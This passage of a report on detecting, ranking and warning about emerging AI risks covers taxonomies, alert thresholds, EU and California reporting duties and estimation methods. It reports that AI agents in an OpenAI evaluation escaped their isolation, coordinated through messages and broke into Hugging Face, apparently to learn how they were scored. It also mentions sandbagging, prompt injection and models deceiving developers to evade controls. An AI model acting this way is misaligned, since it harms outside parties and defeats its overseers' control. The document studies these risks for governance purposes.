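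By the three questions, prompt injection shares a cause with SQL injection, at least loosely, but has a different remedy and a different responsible party. A programmer can fix a database query alone, whereas limiting a model's privileges involves whoever decides what the product may do. These differences justify a separate entry on a security list, and OWASP ranks prompt injection first on its list. In the MIT taxonomy, it can reasonably stay under security vulnerabilities, since that category doesn't imply a particular remedy.

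The analogy was useful at first because security engineers needed only two words to understand what sort of problem they had. David C still uses it to forecast what may come next. Attacks on databases peaked around 2010, when most websites depended on a database and few had adequate protection. Generative AI is now spreading through software in a similar way.

### A category for groups of agents

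Prompt injection got its own name within days of becoming widely known, while multi-agent risk became a category before most of the harms it covers had occurred. Hammond, Chan and colleagues set out the case for this category in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, a February 2025 report for the Cooperative AI Foundation, which supports research on cooperation among AI systems. The foundation acknowledged in *New Report*, a summary published alongside it, that most of the dynamics the report described had not yet emerged.

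The report included a risk only if it arises from the interaction of several agents, becomes much harder to handle because of it, or takes a qualitatively different form. This is a good rule for any new category, because it excludes problems that merely happen to involve two AI systems. Hammond and colleagues then distinguished three ways in which groups of agents fail:

- **Miscoordination:** agents with the same goal fail to cooperate. Two agents working for one family might each assume that the other has ordered the formula.
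- **Conflict:** agents with different goals fail to cooperate. Agents for a thousand families might race to buy the last tins.
- **Collusion:** agents cooperate where people don't want them to. Shops' pricing agents might learn to keep formula expensive.

Hammond and colleagues also listed seven factors that make such failures more likely. Agents may hold private information, or be unable to make promises that others trust. Small changes can spread through a network, and agents that keep adapting to each other can create feedback loops. Competition may favour aggressive agents. A group may acquire abilities or goals that none of its members has, and connections between agents give attackers new ways in. They say that the factors overlap and that the list may not be complete.

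The argument for a separate category is mostly about remedies. Making each agent faithful to its owner doesn't prevent conflict when the owners want different things. An error rate that is acceptable in one agent may not be acceptable in a network where errors compound. The usual practice of testing agents one at a time cannot reveal what a group will do. In the formula rush, every agent would pass its own test. No single developer could prevent the shortage either, so the existing categories also don't identify a responsible party.

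The report names 44 contributors, including researchers at several leading AI companies, but says that authorship does not mean endorsing every claim. The number of contributors is therefore better evidence that the subject had become respectable than that experts agreed on the list.

The MIT repository now has a subdomain for multi-agent risks, 7.6, which was almost certainly introduced in Version 3, of April 2025. The repository started with 23 subdomains, and the edition described in MIT AI Risk Repository's *Repository Updates* (2024) came out two months before the Hammond report. According to the MIT AI Risk Initiative, Version 3 added nine frameworks, bringing the total to 65. The preprint by Slattery and colleagues also covers 65 documents, has 24 subdomains and highlights the Hammond report as a new source on multi-agent risks. The preprint's definition of 7.6 uses much of the report's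 vocabulary, including conflict, collusion, selection pressures and cascading failures.

Two months is very quick for a repository that sometimes takes years to add a framework. It probably helped that Hammond and colleagues had written a taxonomy, which is what the repository collects.

### Classifying the Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was using in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, examined the agents' conduct in a report that August. OpenAI had meant the agents to work in isolation, but they found a way to exchange messages, and many joined the attack. METR thought their main aim was to find out how the evaluation was scoring them.

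The chain has a source (agents seeking information about their scores, with a means of communicating), an event (the break-in) and a victim outside the test. Several MIT subdomains look plausible:

| Subdomain | For | Against |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | It was a cyberattack | The domain is for malicious actors, and no person ordered this |
| Security vulnerabilities and attacks | The agents exploited weaknesses in computer systems | Better defences at the victim would not change the agents' conduct |
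| AI pursuing its own goals | The agents acted against their developer's wishes to learn about their scores | The remedies mostly concern a single system |
| Multi-agent risks | Agents that should have been separate worked together | A single agent might have attempted the same thing |

The last objection matters most. If one agent working alone would have got just as far, the group is incidental and the case belongs under AI pursuing its own goals. If the agents succeeded by sharing what each had found, then watching or blocking their communication is an essential remedy, and multi-agent risk is the better main category. The exchange of messages favours multi-agent risk, but a coder should also record AI pursuing its own goals.

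The incident therefore needs no new category, though some existing definitions fit it poorly. Hammond and colleagues associate collusion with competitive settings such as markets, and these agents were not competitors. Widening the definition to include agents that developers meant to keep apart would cover this case. The timing is also hard to classify because the incident was a test that harmed an outside company. Neither "before deployment" nor "after deployment" describes it well, so a coder using the Causal Taxonomy would probably have to choose "other". Slattery and colleagues concede that several stages might represent timing better than two.

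### Labels, dimensions and identifiers

Cases like this suggest that a risk may need more than one category. Slattery and colleagues put each risk in the single most relevant domain, which keeps the totals simple, although they say the domains are not mutually exclusive. Allowing several labels would preserve more of the chain, so that a search for either multi-agent risks or misaligned goals would find the Hugging Face incident.

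Adding labels takes a coder almost no effort, so a cautious one may attach six to every case. Searches then return too many results, and six teams may each assume that another is handling the case. A sensible compromise is to give each case one main category, which determines who has to act, and at most two others. Calculating kappa separately for each label shows which ones coders apply consistently.

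Chin's paper goes further. It describes each risk by its position on seven dimensions and suggests remedies for many of those positions. The table applies the dimensions to the rush on infant formula.

| Dimension | What it distinguishes | The formula rush | One suggested remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intent | Intentional or not | Unintentional | Analyse the causes of AI incidents |
| Competency | The AI succeeds at something harmful, or fails at something useful | Competent | Evaluate capabilities |
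| Entity | Humans, AI or both | Both | Frameworks for collaboration between people and AI |
| Polarity | One agent or several | Several | Map how the agents interact |
| Linearity | A direct path to harm, or feedback and cascades | Non-linear | Analyse the whole system, not only its parts |
| Reach | Harm to those involved, or to outsiders | Outsiders, who shop in person | Assess the wider impact |
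| Order | A direct effect, or a consequence of an earlier one | Direct | None specific |

The main advantage of using seven dimensions is that a new risk may be just a new combination of their values. There are 192 possible combinations (the MIT gap search has the same number of cells, by coincidence), so a scanner could describe the formula rush before anyone had thought of a multi-agent category. However, the remedies are very general, and a shop could not work out from "evaluate capabilities" how to keep formula on its shelves.

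Dimensions need coding rules as much as categories do. Chin classes the reach of chemical and biological weapons as internal, meaning that the consequences fall mostly on those involved in the activity. Most people would surely count the victims of a released pathogen as outsiders. Like a fixed set of categories, a fixed set of dimensions can also leave things out. The list has no dimension for speed, which makes slow harms hard to record.

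Extensible identifiers make it easier to add a category, but they don't help decide whether the category is justified. In the system for testing strategic behaviour described by Kumarage and colleagues, each risk category has a code such as RISK-08, and each subcategory a longer one such as RISK-08-02. Maintainers can register a new code without changing the rest of the testing system. The MIT team numbered its subdomains by position, so when it split one entry in the third round, "lack of capability" moved from 7.2 to 7.3 and AI welfare from 7.4 to 7.5. Giving each entry a permanent code that is never reused would prevent the same number from referring to different risks in different versions.

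A scanner can combine these methods by giving each candidate a permanent code and a main category, adding a second label where the remedy requires it, and recording the dimensions as search terms.

### What "other" conceals

In *Sorting Things Out* (1999), Geoffrey Bowker and Susan Leigh Star studied how classifications work in practice, including the international list of diseases that doctors use to record causes of death. They noted that a residual category can honestly record uncertainty when a more precise code would give a false impression of knowledge. But a doctor in a hurry may also use it, so the category's total can include deaths that might have been explained with more time.

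The same thing happened in the MIT Causal Taxonomy. In the first round of revision, the coders complained that "ambiguous" covered both risks with an unclear cause and risks caused by something other than people or AI, and they proposed separate codes. In the second round, the team cut every variable to three options for simplicity, and "other" again covered both. This makes the taxonomy easier to use, but a fifth of its entries are now coded "other" for entity, without distinguishing unclear causes from causes that are neither people nor AI. Risks of the second kind are far more interesting to anyone looking for new ones.

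Bowker and Star also stressed that every category makes some points of view visible and silences others. The people whose cases end up under "other" often have the least influence over the list of categories. If the pharmacy codes ten complaints from carers as "other: miscellaneous", its monthly report will show a small, uninteresting number, and the carers, who know that all ten have the same cause, don't see the report.

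A scanner can keep the residual category useful by requiring a reason with every entry. Four reasons are usually enough: the chain is incomplete, no category fits, several fit equally well, or the coder ran out of time. Somebody should then reread the entries regularly, looking for several that share a mechanism. Ten cases marked "no category fits" could well be the start of a new category, but if ten are marked "ran out of time", the scan needs another coder.

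### Do new categories fragment effort?

One objection to new categories is that the field already has too many. Slattery and colleagues complain that competing taxonomies make it very hard to combine research, and that documents use words such as "privacy" for quite different harms. A longer list also leaves less time to test each category. A team with 96 hours for testing can give four hours to each of 24 categories, but only two to each of 48, which may not be enough to find anything.

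The complaint is strongest against new taxonomies. If each organisation invents its own list, nobody can add up the results, whereas a new entry in a shared list gives everyone the same place to look. The tool described in MIT AI Risk Repository's *Introducing the AI Risk Navigator* makes this easier by showing the risks, incidents and governance documents for each subdomain side by side. Before multi-agent risk had a subdomain, someone looking for documents about it would have had to search several others. The tool is less helpful for a harm without an entry, because users must first choose a domain or subdomain.

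A well-chosen category can also bring scattered work together. Prompt injection now has its own research literature, and David C notes that many courses for developers include it. Without the name, engineers who thought they were dealing with a translation bug or a rude chatbot would probably have had less reason to share their findings with each other.

Adding a category takes testing time, so anyone who proposes one should have to name a remedy that the existing entries do not suggest and somebody able to apply it. Scanners should also be willing to merge categories whose remedies turn out to be the same, as the MIT team did with autonomous weapons. By this standard, "products that encourage overreliance" qualifies as a category because a supplier can change what it rewards. "Overreliance among parents" does not need its own category, since a parent and a pensioner who trust the same assistant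 too much need much the same help.

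## Ranking candidates and deciding when to warn

A productive scan finds more candidate risks than anyone can investigate. Those running it must choose which ones to investigate and which justify a public warning that may turn out to be wrong.

### Ranking without reliable probabilities

Engineers often rank risks by multiplying probability by severity. For a new AI risk, the probability may be little more than a guess, and even the percentages from a large expert panel summarise belief. Ziosi and colleagues note that AI changes too fast for a stable scientific consensus to form. A team can still compare candidates on five questions that don't need a precise probability:

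- severity: how bad would the harm be, and for how many people?
- reversibility: could anyone undo it?
- speed of spread: how many more people will it reach before the team looks again?
- quality of evidence: is there an argument, a single case, a replicated test or a set of independent reports?
- value of acting early: how much harder will the remedy be in a year?

The table applies these questions to the candidates from the pharmacy and shopping examples.

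| Candidate | Severity | Reversible? | Spread | Evidence | Value of acting early |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unread recalls | High, for a few families | Not if a baby is poisoned | Days | None yet, but easy to test | High before the next recall |
| Reassured parents | High, for a few children | Usually | Months | A few reports | Moderate |
| Rush on infant formula | Moderate | Yes, once shops restock | Hours | An argument | Moderate, since more companies will have to agree later |
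| Lost price knowledge | Low for each person, but many people | Slowly | Years | An argument | High, before shops close their public websites |
| States that neglect citizens | Very high | Perhaps not | Decades | An argument | High, while citizens can still object |

Weak evidence is a reason to gather more, so it should influence what the team does about a candidate, not how important the candidate is. Scoring each column from 1 to 5 and multiplying the scores would let weak evidence lower a candidate's rank. For example, a possible catastrophe that scores 5 for severity and 1 for evidence gets a total of 5, while a well-documented nuisance that scores 2 and 3 gets 6. The nuisance ranks higher only because nobody has looked into the catastrophe.

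The World Internet Conference report sorts risks by urgency and potential consequences. Urgency depends on how often harm already occurs, how fast it spreads and how long people have to intervene. Consequences depend on reach, duration and reversibility. Urgent but local harms need quick containment, and widespread harms that build up slowly need long-term monitoring. Harms that are urgent, widespread and hard to undo need safeguards before deployment. Everything else goes to routine management.

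The scheme is practical, but it has no numerical thresholds, so two teams could easily place the same risk differently. It also measures urgency partly by harm that has already occurred, which puts new risks at a disadvantage. The formula rush would score zero for past harm, even though a rumour could empty the shelves in a morning.

### Four levels of response

After ranking the candidates, the team also needs to choose a response to each one. It should require more evidence when a wrong choice would do more harm.

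| Level | Evidence needed | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watch | A mechanism and an early sign to look for | A named person checks for the sign on a set date | States that neglect citizens |
| Investigate | One credible observation, or a good argument that the harm would be severe and hard to undo | The team spends time or money finding out | Lost price knowledge: compare what agent users and other shoppers pay |
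| Alert | Independent reports or a replicated test, with the obvious alternative explanations checked | The team tells people who could respond, publicly if necessary | Reassured parents, if families without the assistant ring the doctor sooner |
| Act | Enough to justify the cost of a particular remedy | Whoever controls the product or the rules applies the remedy | Unread recalls, if agents fail to pass on a test notice |

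Some actions require no more certainty than a warning does. After the first nurse's report, the pharmacy's supplier could make its assistant list the symptoms that need a doctor, because that change is easy to make and to reverse. Withdrawing the assistant would require much better evidence.

Chatbot-related delusions could have moved through these levels. When Østergaard published his 2023 editorial, he had a mechanism but no cases. That was enough to justify watching for cases, and probably enough to ask a few clinics to look for them. By May 2025, several families had independently described the same pattern, which justified an alert. OpenAI's testers had also said that the April update felt slightly off, which was enough to justify an investigation, and delaying the update by a few days would have done the company little harm.

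An alert should separate what the team has observed from what it fears. *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) is a fairly good model. This press release from the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a group of 40 experts that the UN General Assembly established, presents the panel's brief on the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. The panel distinguished what the incident showed from how more capable agents might behave. It did not predict a severe loss of control, nor did it treat uncertainty about that outcome as evidence that such systems will stay controllable.

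### When a warning is worth the false alarms

Suppose a scan produces 200 candidates, and 10 of them will become serious. The team flags 8 of the 10, along with 38 of the other 190.

| | Becomes serious | Does not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Flagged** | 8 | 38 | 46 |
| **Not flagged** | 2 | 152 | 154 |
| **Total** | 10 | 190 | 200 |

The team has caught 80% of the serious risks and correctly passed over 80% of the other candidates. Someone who judged the scan by its flags alone would think it had failed, because only 17% of them are right (8 of 46). That share is low because the other candidates outnumber the serious risks by 19 to one.

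Whether the team should warn depends on what the two outcomes are worth. Say that a false alarm costs 1 unit in wasted effort and that a timely warning about a real risk saves 20. If p is the probability that a candidate will become serious, a warning pays on average when

20p > 1 − p, so p > 1/21, or about 5%

The flagged candidates are well above this threshold at 17%, and the unflagged ones are well below it at about 1% (2 ÷ 154). Warning about all 46 flagged candidates saves 122 units (8 × 20 − 38), while warning about all 200 candidates would save only 10 (10 × 20 − 190). The scan is therefore worth running even though most of its flags are wrong.

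The result depends heavily on the figure of 20. If a warning could save 1,000 units, the threshold would fall to about 0.1%. Nobody can reliably tell a probability of 0.1% from one of 0.01%, so anyone with a frightening enough story could justify a warning. The four levels help because an unnecessary investigation usually does less harm than an unnecessary public warning. A team can investigate a possible catastrophe on the strength of a good argument, and wait for some evidence before warning the public.

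### When people stop listening

The calculation assumes that people pay as much attention to the hundredth warning as to the first. Economists Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter found in 2009 that tornadoes in the United States killed and injured more people in areas with a higher recent rate of false alarms. AI warnings are rarer and come from many groups, so false alarms may have a weaker effect, but one group's false alarms could unfairly reduce trust in another's warnings.

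Suppose each false alarm makes people 5% less likely to heed the next warning, and that real and false warnings come in random order. With 38 false alarms, people will heed a real warning about 44% of the time on average:

(1 − 0.95^39) / (39 × 0.05) = 0.44

The team could also investigate its 46 flagged candidates before warning anyone. Suppose it correctly rules out 29 of the 38 that would come to nothing, but also wrongly rules out one of the 8 serious risks. The team would then issue 16 warnings, 7 of them correct.

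| Policy | Warnings | Right | Units saved if trust holds | Units saved if trust erodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warn about everything | 200 | 10 | 10 | −169 |
| Warn about every flagged candidate | 46 | 8 | 122 | 33 |
| Investigate, then warn | 16 | 7 | 131 | 103 |

If trust holds, investigating first gains only 9 units, so it is worthwhile only if it costs less than about 0.2 units per candidate. If trust erodes, it gains 70 units and is worthwhile at a cost of up to about 1.5 units per candidate, which is more than the direct cost of a false alarm.

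The table does not account for how long an investigation takes. When a harm spreads within days, the team may do better to warn a few people privately while it keeps checking. For example, a shop warned privately about the formula rush can limit purchases to two tins, and if the concern proves wrong, the public will not have heard a false alarm.

### Where a warning can go

A team that decides to warn needs someone to receive the warning. Most official channels started from a list of known risks or harms, so the table also shows what happens to a risk outside the list.

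| Channel | Named risks or harms | Does a risk outside the list trigger a duty? |
|---|---|---|
| AI Risk Management Framework, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), 2023 | None in Measure 3, on tracking risks | No, because the framework is voluntary |
| EU Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, 2025 | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks; loss of control; cyber offence; harmful manipulation | Yes, once the developer concludes that the risk is systemic |
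| Qualified alert by the EU's scientific panel | None | Yes, the EU's AI Office must decide whether to respond |
| EU reports of serious incidents | Four kinds of harm | Yes, if one of those harms has occurred |
| California's SB 53 | Four kinds of critical safety incident | Only if an incident meets one of the four definitions |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, April 2025 | Three tracked categories | No fixed safeguards, though five research categories get further study |

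NIST's wording leaves the most room for new risks. Under Measure 3.1, organisations should have the people, methods and documents to regularly identify and track "existing, unanticipated, and emergent" risks. Measure 3.2 covers risks that are hard to assess with available techniques, and Measure 3.3 covers feedback from users and affected communities. A company that did all this would probably hear about the reassured parents early, but companies can ignore the framework without penalty.

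Developers who sign the EU Code's safety chapter must assess the four named risks and run a structured search for others. The search covers threats to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. Two of the Code's signs of a systemic risk, high speed and effects that are difficult or impossible to reverse, overlap with the ranking criteria above. Developers must also include open-ended testing in their evaluations.

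However, the developer decides whether a new risk qualifies as systemic, and under the AI Act a systemic risk has to be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models. A developer could argue that chatbot-related delusions fall outside this definition because they come from flattery, which doesn't require an advanced model. That argument isn't obviously wrong, which leaves a gap in the Code.

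### Developers' provisional categories

Some developers keep a second list for risks they don't yet understand. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's framework tracked biological and chemical risks, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. It listed other risks separately as research categories: long-range autonomy, sandbagging (a model hiding its abilities), autonomous replication, undermining safeguards, and nuclear and radiological risks. Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework similarly described its approach to misaligned models as exploratory.

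A provisional list is useful because it gives staff a reason to study a risk before they can measure it. But moving a risk to OpenAI's main list was difficult, because it had to be plausible, measurable, severe, newly made possible by AI, and either instantaneous or irremediable. New risks are often hard to measure. Gradual disempowerment is slow, so it could qualify only if somebody showed that it was irremediable, and by then a warning would be of little use.

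California law makes these documents more important. According to Stelling and colleagues, SB 53 requires large developers of advanced models to publish a framework and allows fines of up to $1 million each time a developer violates its own, though what counts as a violation is unclear. A promise to look for unknown risks could therefore become enforceable. Few developers have made such a promise, and the possibility of a fine gives them a reason not to make one.

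### Qualified alerts in the EU

The EU's scientific panel has the most promising official channel for reporting an unfamiliar risk. Under Article 90 of the AI Act (reproduced at ai-act-law.eu), the panel can send the AI Office a qualified alert when it suspects that a general-purpose model poses a "concrete identifiable risk" at EU level, even if the risk isn't on any list. It can also send an alert when it suspects that a model meets the Act's conditions for posing systemic risk.

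According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026), an alert allows the European Commission to request documents, evaluate the model and ask for changes. The Commission may also designate the model as posing systemic risk, which gives its developer further duties.

Under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025), any panel member may start preparing an alert, but a majority of the whole panel, at least 31 of its 60 members, must approve it. The AI Office then has two weeks from when it considers the alert complete to decide whether to take measures or close the alert.

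A majority vote protects developers from one member's private theory, but it also recreates the problem with median ranks, because an expert who has seen new evidence has to persuade 30 colleagues who haven't. The regulation helps a little by letting three members ask for a public hearing to gather evidence. But it provides for payment only when the AI Office has requested the work, so members apparently aren't paid for alerts they prepare on their own initiative.

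An alert must also name a contact at the company that provides the model. This requirement suits a flaw in one product, but it is awkward for the formula rush, where agents from a dozen companies each behave properly, and hardly workable for gradual disempowerment.

The panel does not seem to have used this power yet. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, published on 25 November 2026, describes the panel's work so far without mentioning an alert. The regulation doesn't explicitly list alerts among the documents the Commission must publish, so the panel could have issued one confidentially. After a special meeting in October on loss-of-control incidents, the panel had some influence less formally, by contributing questions that the AI Office sent to OpenAI and Anthropic.

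### Duties to report incidents

Under the AI Act, developers of models with systemic risk must report serious incidents. An incident counts if it directly or indirectly leads to a death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of fundamental rights law, or serious harm to property or the environment. The definition is based on the kind of harm, so a developer has to report a death even if nobody has a name for what caused it. Under the Code, the first report is due within two days for disrupted infrastructure, 10 days for a death and 15 days for serious harm to someone's health.

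The deadlines start when the developer knows or reasonably suspects that its model was involved. For a new risk, recognizing that involvement may be the hardest part. A company that had never heard of chatbot-related delusions would have little reason to connect a user's hospital stay with its product. Near misses generally fall outside the definition because no harm has occurred.

California's law is narrower. Developers of advanced models have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services. This covers:

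- tampering with or theft of a model's weights, or loss of control of a model, if it causes death or injury;
- harm from a catastrophic risk;
- a model deceiving its developer to evade controls, outside a test designed to elicit this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

A catastrophic risk must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Ten thousand separate cases of delusion would not qualify, nor would a gradual loss of skill. A separate California law, SB 243, requires companion chatbots to have procedures for users who express suicidal thoughts. Legislators passed it after such cases had become widely known, so it does little to address harms that are still unfamiliar.

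The first large test of the EU's rules was the summer's series of break-ins by AI agents. Reuters' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* (2026) quotes an official saying that OpenAI and Anthropic had told the Commission about incidents before they became public. By November, however, Commissioner Henna Virkkunen said that the Commission had received reports but lacked an overall view, and had learned of some cases from the press, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). She added that companies sometimes don't know what their own agents are doing.

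Early warning therefore also requires somebody to put individual reports together. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) describes an open letter to EU leaders that makes a related complaint, that the most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves. The problem extends beyond Europe. When the World Internet Conference assessed 24 countries, fewer than 30% had fairly stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses.

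People outside the companies have other options. The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants* lists a complaints tool, a whistleblower tool and a channel for businesses that build on other companies' models. All three are for suspected breaches of the Act. The nurse who noticed late toddlers doesn't suspect anyone of breaking the law, so she would do better to write to the supplier, her health authority and an incident database.

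### When a predicted harm does not arrive

A warning isn't necessarily a false alarm if the harm doesn't appear, though people tend to call it one. Precautions may have averted the harm. The harm may depend on a capability or a price that AI systems haven't reached yet. Or the mechanism may be real, but the warning was wrong about whom it would hurt and how.

Each explanation predicts something different. If precautions averted the harm, it should appear where nobody took them. If the harm was only delayed, it should appear once the missing condition is met. If the harm took another form, the same technique should turn up in other kinds of cases. A false alarm is the best explanation when the conditions were met, nobody took precautions and still nothing happened. Without these checks, anyone whose warning failed could claim that it prevented the harm.

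### OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2

In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that wrote unusually coherent text for its time. The company feared people would use it to produce fake news, spam and abuse, or to impersonate others, so it published only a version less than a tenth of the full size. It called this decision an experiment and acknowledged that it might be the wrong one. Many news outlets left this uncertainty out of their headlines and described the model as too dangerous to release.

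OpenAI released larger versions in May and August, and the full model in November, when it said it had found no strong evidence of misuse. Critics had objected that withholding the model made it harder for outside researchers to check the company's claims, and that the warning was good publicity.

The full release helps show whether the delay had averted anything. From November 2019 anyone could use the full model, and two researchers from Brown University had published a replica of similar size that August. No wave of machine-written fake news followed, so the warning about GPT-2 itself was most likely a false alarm.

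OpenAI's warning about GPT-2 was early. OpenAI was right about how language models could be misused, but GPT-2 wrote too poorly to be much use to people who wanted to misuse it. People later used better models for much of what OpenAI had feared. Magazines had to close their submissions because of machine-written stories, and since 2024 OpenAI has reported finding propagandists and fraudsters among its own users.

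Researchers made good use of the nine-month delay, studying how convincing the text was and how well software could detect it. But sceptics have often cited GPT-2 when dismissing later warnings, which is the loss of trust that the second calculation was meant to account for. A more specific warning that models somewhat better than GPT-2 would make fake text cheap to produce might have seemed much more accurate in hindsight.

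### Deepfakes and the 2024 elections

Before the many national elections of 2024, experts warned that deepfakes (realistic fake images, audio or video) could mislead voters on a large scale. The World Economic Forum's *Global Risks Report 2024* ranked misinformation and disinformation first among risks for the next two years. The fear seemed justified in January, when voters in New Hampshire received calls that imitated President Biden's voice and told them not to vote in the primary.

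The overall effect was much smaller than predicted. Meta reported that AI content made up less than 1% of the misinformation its fact-checkers rated during major elections that year. The Alan Turing Institute found 27 pieces of AI content that went viral around the British, French and European elections, and no evidence that they changed a result. Neither figure covers private messages well, and AI content could have damaged voters' trust without changing a result.

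Precautions could be part of the reason for the small effect, though probably not the main one. The US communications regulator declared within weeks that existing law restricted AI voices in automated calls, and 20 technology companies agreed in February to work against deceptive election content. But researchers Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan examined 78 election deepfakes from around the world and found that half were not meant to deceive. Most of the deceptive ones could have been made cheaply without AI. These findings suggest that propagandists had little need for deepfakes.

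The technique did cause harm elsewhere. The World Internet Conference report cites FBI records of campaigns since April 2025 in which criminals imitated senior officials' voices to get access to accounts, sensitive information or money. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports that the European Commission opened an investigation into X in January 2026 after sexually explicit manipulated images made with its Grok tool appeared on the platform. Election deepfakes have also continued. Before Ireland's 2025 presidential election, a fake video claimed that the candidate Catherine Connolly, who went on to win, had withdrawn.

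The concern about deepfakes was therefore justified, but the prediction about election results was largely a false alarm. Forecasters had focused on the victims they were most worried about. If they had warned that anyone could now cheaply copy a voice or face, banks and schools would have had as much reason to listen as election officials.

### Collingridge's dilemma

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge described a problem that affects every warning about a new technology. While a technology is young, people can change it easily but can't foresee the harm it will do. By the time the harm is obvious, so many people depend on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive.

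In 2022, for example, developers could easily have limited the harm from prompt injection by restricting what assistants were allowed to do, but the attack mostly produced embarrassing replies. Now that companies have connected assistants to email and payments, the danger is obvious, but the same restrictions would break products that people use every day.

With the earlier figures, if the team waits until it knows exactly which 8 of its 46 flagged candidates are serious, each warning saves only 5 units instead of 20. Waiting therefore saves 40 units in total, while warning immediately saves 122. If false alarms erode trust, however, warning immediately saves only 33 units, slightly less than waiting. In that case, investigating first and then warning saves the most, 103 units, provided the investigation takes little enough time and effort.

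Collingridge favored decisions that people can easily correct. By this standard, OpenAI's staged release was more defensible than its prediction. The company could publish the full model at any time, but could never have taken it back from everyone who had downloaded it. The supplier of a shopping agent faces a similar choice over the recall notices. It can show the family every notice and stop if they complain, but if it withholds one, the baby may drink the formula before the family can act.

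## Measuring what a scan missed and how often it was right

Some years after a scan, a team can check its warnings against what happened. It can't look up the risks it overlooked, but it can estimate how many there were, using methods from engineering, code-breaking and ecology.

### A place on the list for the unknown

In 1975, a US government study listed the ways a nuclear reactor could fail and estimated how likely each was. Critics objected that no such list is ever complete, and that the accidents to worry about were the ones the analysts hadn't thought of. In *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, Kaplan and Garrick (1981) agreed that the critics had a point and proposed a way to deal with it.

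Kaplan and Garrick define risk as a set of triplets, each made up of a scenario, its likelihood and its consequences. They add one more scenario to cover everything the analysts have not thought of. This differs from a taxonomy's residual category, which holds odd cases that somebody has already reported.

Adding the residual scenario makes the list logically complete. Analysts can then estimate how probable that scenario is, instead of only objecting that the list is incomplete. They always have some evidence, because nothing in the residual scenario has happened yet. If it had, they would have listed it by name. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating a probability on new evidence, shows how much this evidence should change their estimate.

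Suppose the pharmacy's supplier thinks serious failures of an unlisted kind might occur once a year, once in 10 years or once in 100 years, and considers these rates equally likely. Ten years then pass without one. The supplier multiplies each starting probability by the chance of ten years without a failure at that rate, e^(−10 × rate), and rescales the results to add up to 100%.

| Rate of unlisted failures | Probability before | Chance of ten quiet years | Probability after |
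|---|---|---|---|
| Once a year | 33% | 0.005% | Under 0.01% |
| Once in 10 years | 33% | 37% | 29% |
| Once in 100 years | 33% | 90% | 71% |

The expected rate falls from 0.37 failures a year to 0.036, or about one in 28 years.

Ten years of experience is hard to get for AI because suppliers replace their models often, and an old model's record without failures is weak evidence about the new one. Kaplan and Garrick also use the experience of similar plants, so ten pharmacies with the same assistant could supply ten years of experience in one year. Pooling works for sudden failures, but a harm that takes three years to develop would not appear at any of the pharmacies in that year. Years without a failure also count only if somebody would have noticed one. The calculation gives only the rate of failure, not how severe a failure would be.

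Kaplan and Garrick point out that every alternative to reactors has unlisted risks too, so an incomplete list is not in itself a reason to reject reactors. A pharmacy that scraps its assistant and goes back to telephones also faces unlisted risks, but its residual scenario should be much smaller because pharmacies have used telephones for a century.

### The chance that the next incident is of a new type

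An archive of incidents contains better evidence about the types of incident it has not yet recorded, because it shows how many of the recorded types are rare. Alan Turing worked out how to use this information while breaking German codes in the Second World War, and his colleague I. J. Good published the method in 1953.

Suppose an archive holds 500 incidents of 60 types, and 15 of those types have occurred only once. The Good–Turing estimate follows in four steps:

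1. Take one incident out and ask whether any of the other 499 is of the same type.
2. Put it back and do the same for every other incident. The answer is "no" 15 times, once for each type with a single incident.
3. An incident picked at random is therefore new to the rest of the archive 15 times in 500, or 3% of the time.
4. The next incident will be in almost the same position relative to the 500 as each of these was to the other 499. The chance that it will be of a new type is therefore also about 3%.

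The estimate is rough because it rests on only 15 single incidents, and anything from 1% to 5% is plausible. It also doesn't show how many types remain unseen. The unseen 3% could be about ten types that each make up 0.3% of incidents, or 300 types that each make up 0.01%.

The result depends heavily on how people keep the archive.

| Version of the archive | Types seen once | Incidents | Estimate |
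|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 15 | 500 | 3% |
| Coders merge ten of the single incidents into broader types | 5 | 500 | 1% |
| Coders divide the types more finely | 70 | 500 | 14% |
| Ten of the single incidents enter twice, from two news sites | 5 | 510 | 1% |

All four rows describe the same world, so a team should fix its categories and remove duplicates before it calculates anything. It should not compare its estimate with one from an archive that uses different categories.

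Careful coding can't account for new models, because the next incident may come from a system that can do things earlier ones couldn't. A team can at least test for this by making the estimate, keeping the categories fixed and waiting for another 100 incidents. If nothing has changed, about three new types should appear. Ten would be very unlikely by chance and would suggest that either the systems or the reporting had changed.

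### Two teams and the risks neither found

Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by marking and releasing one catch, then counting the marked fish in a second catch. Two teams that scan separately can use this method, called capture–recapture, to estimate the number of risks.

Say the first team finds 40 risks and the second finds 30, of which 12 are also on the first team's list. The second team has found 12 of the first team's 40, or 30%. If it has also found 30% of all the risks there are, then its 30 risks are 30% of the total:

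total = 40 × 30 / 12 = 100

Together the teams have found 58 (40 + 30 − 12), so they have missed 42. But a standard approximation gives a 95% interval of about 65 to 130 for the total, so they may have missed as few as 7 or as many as 70.

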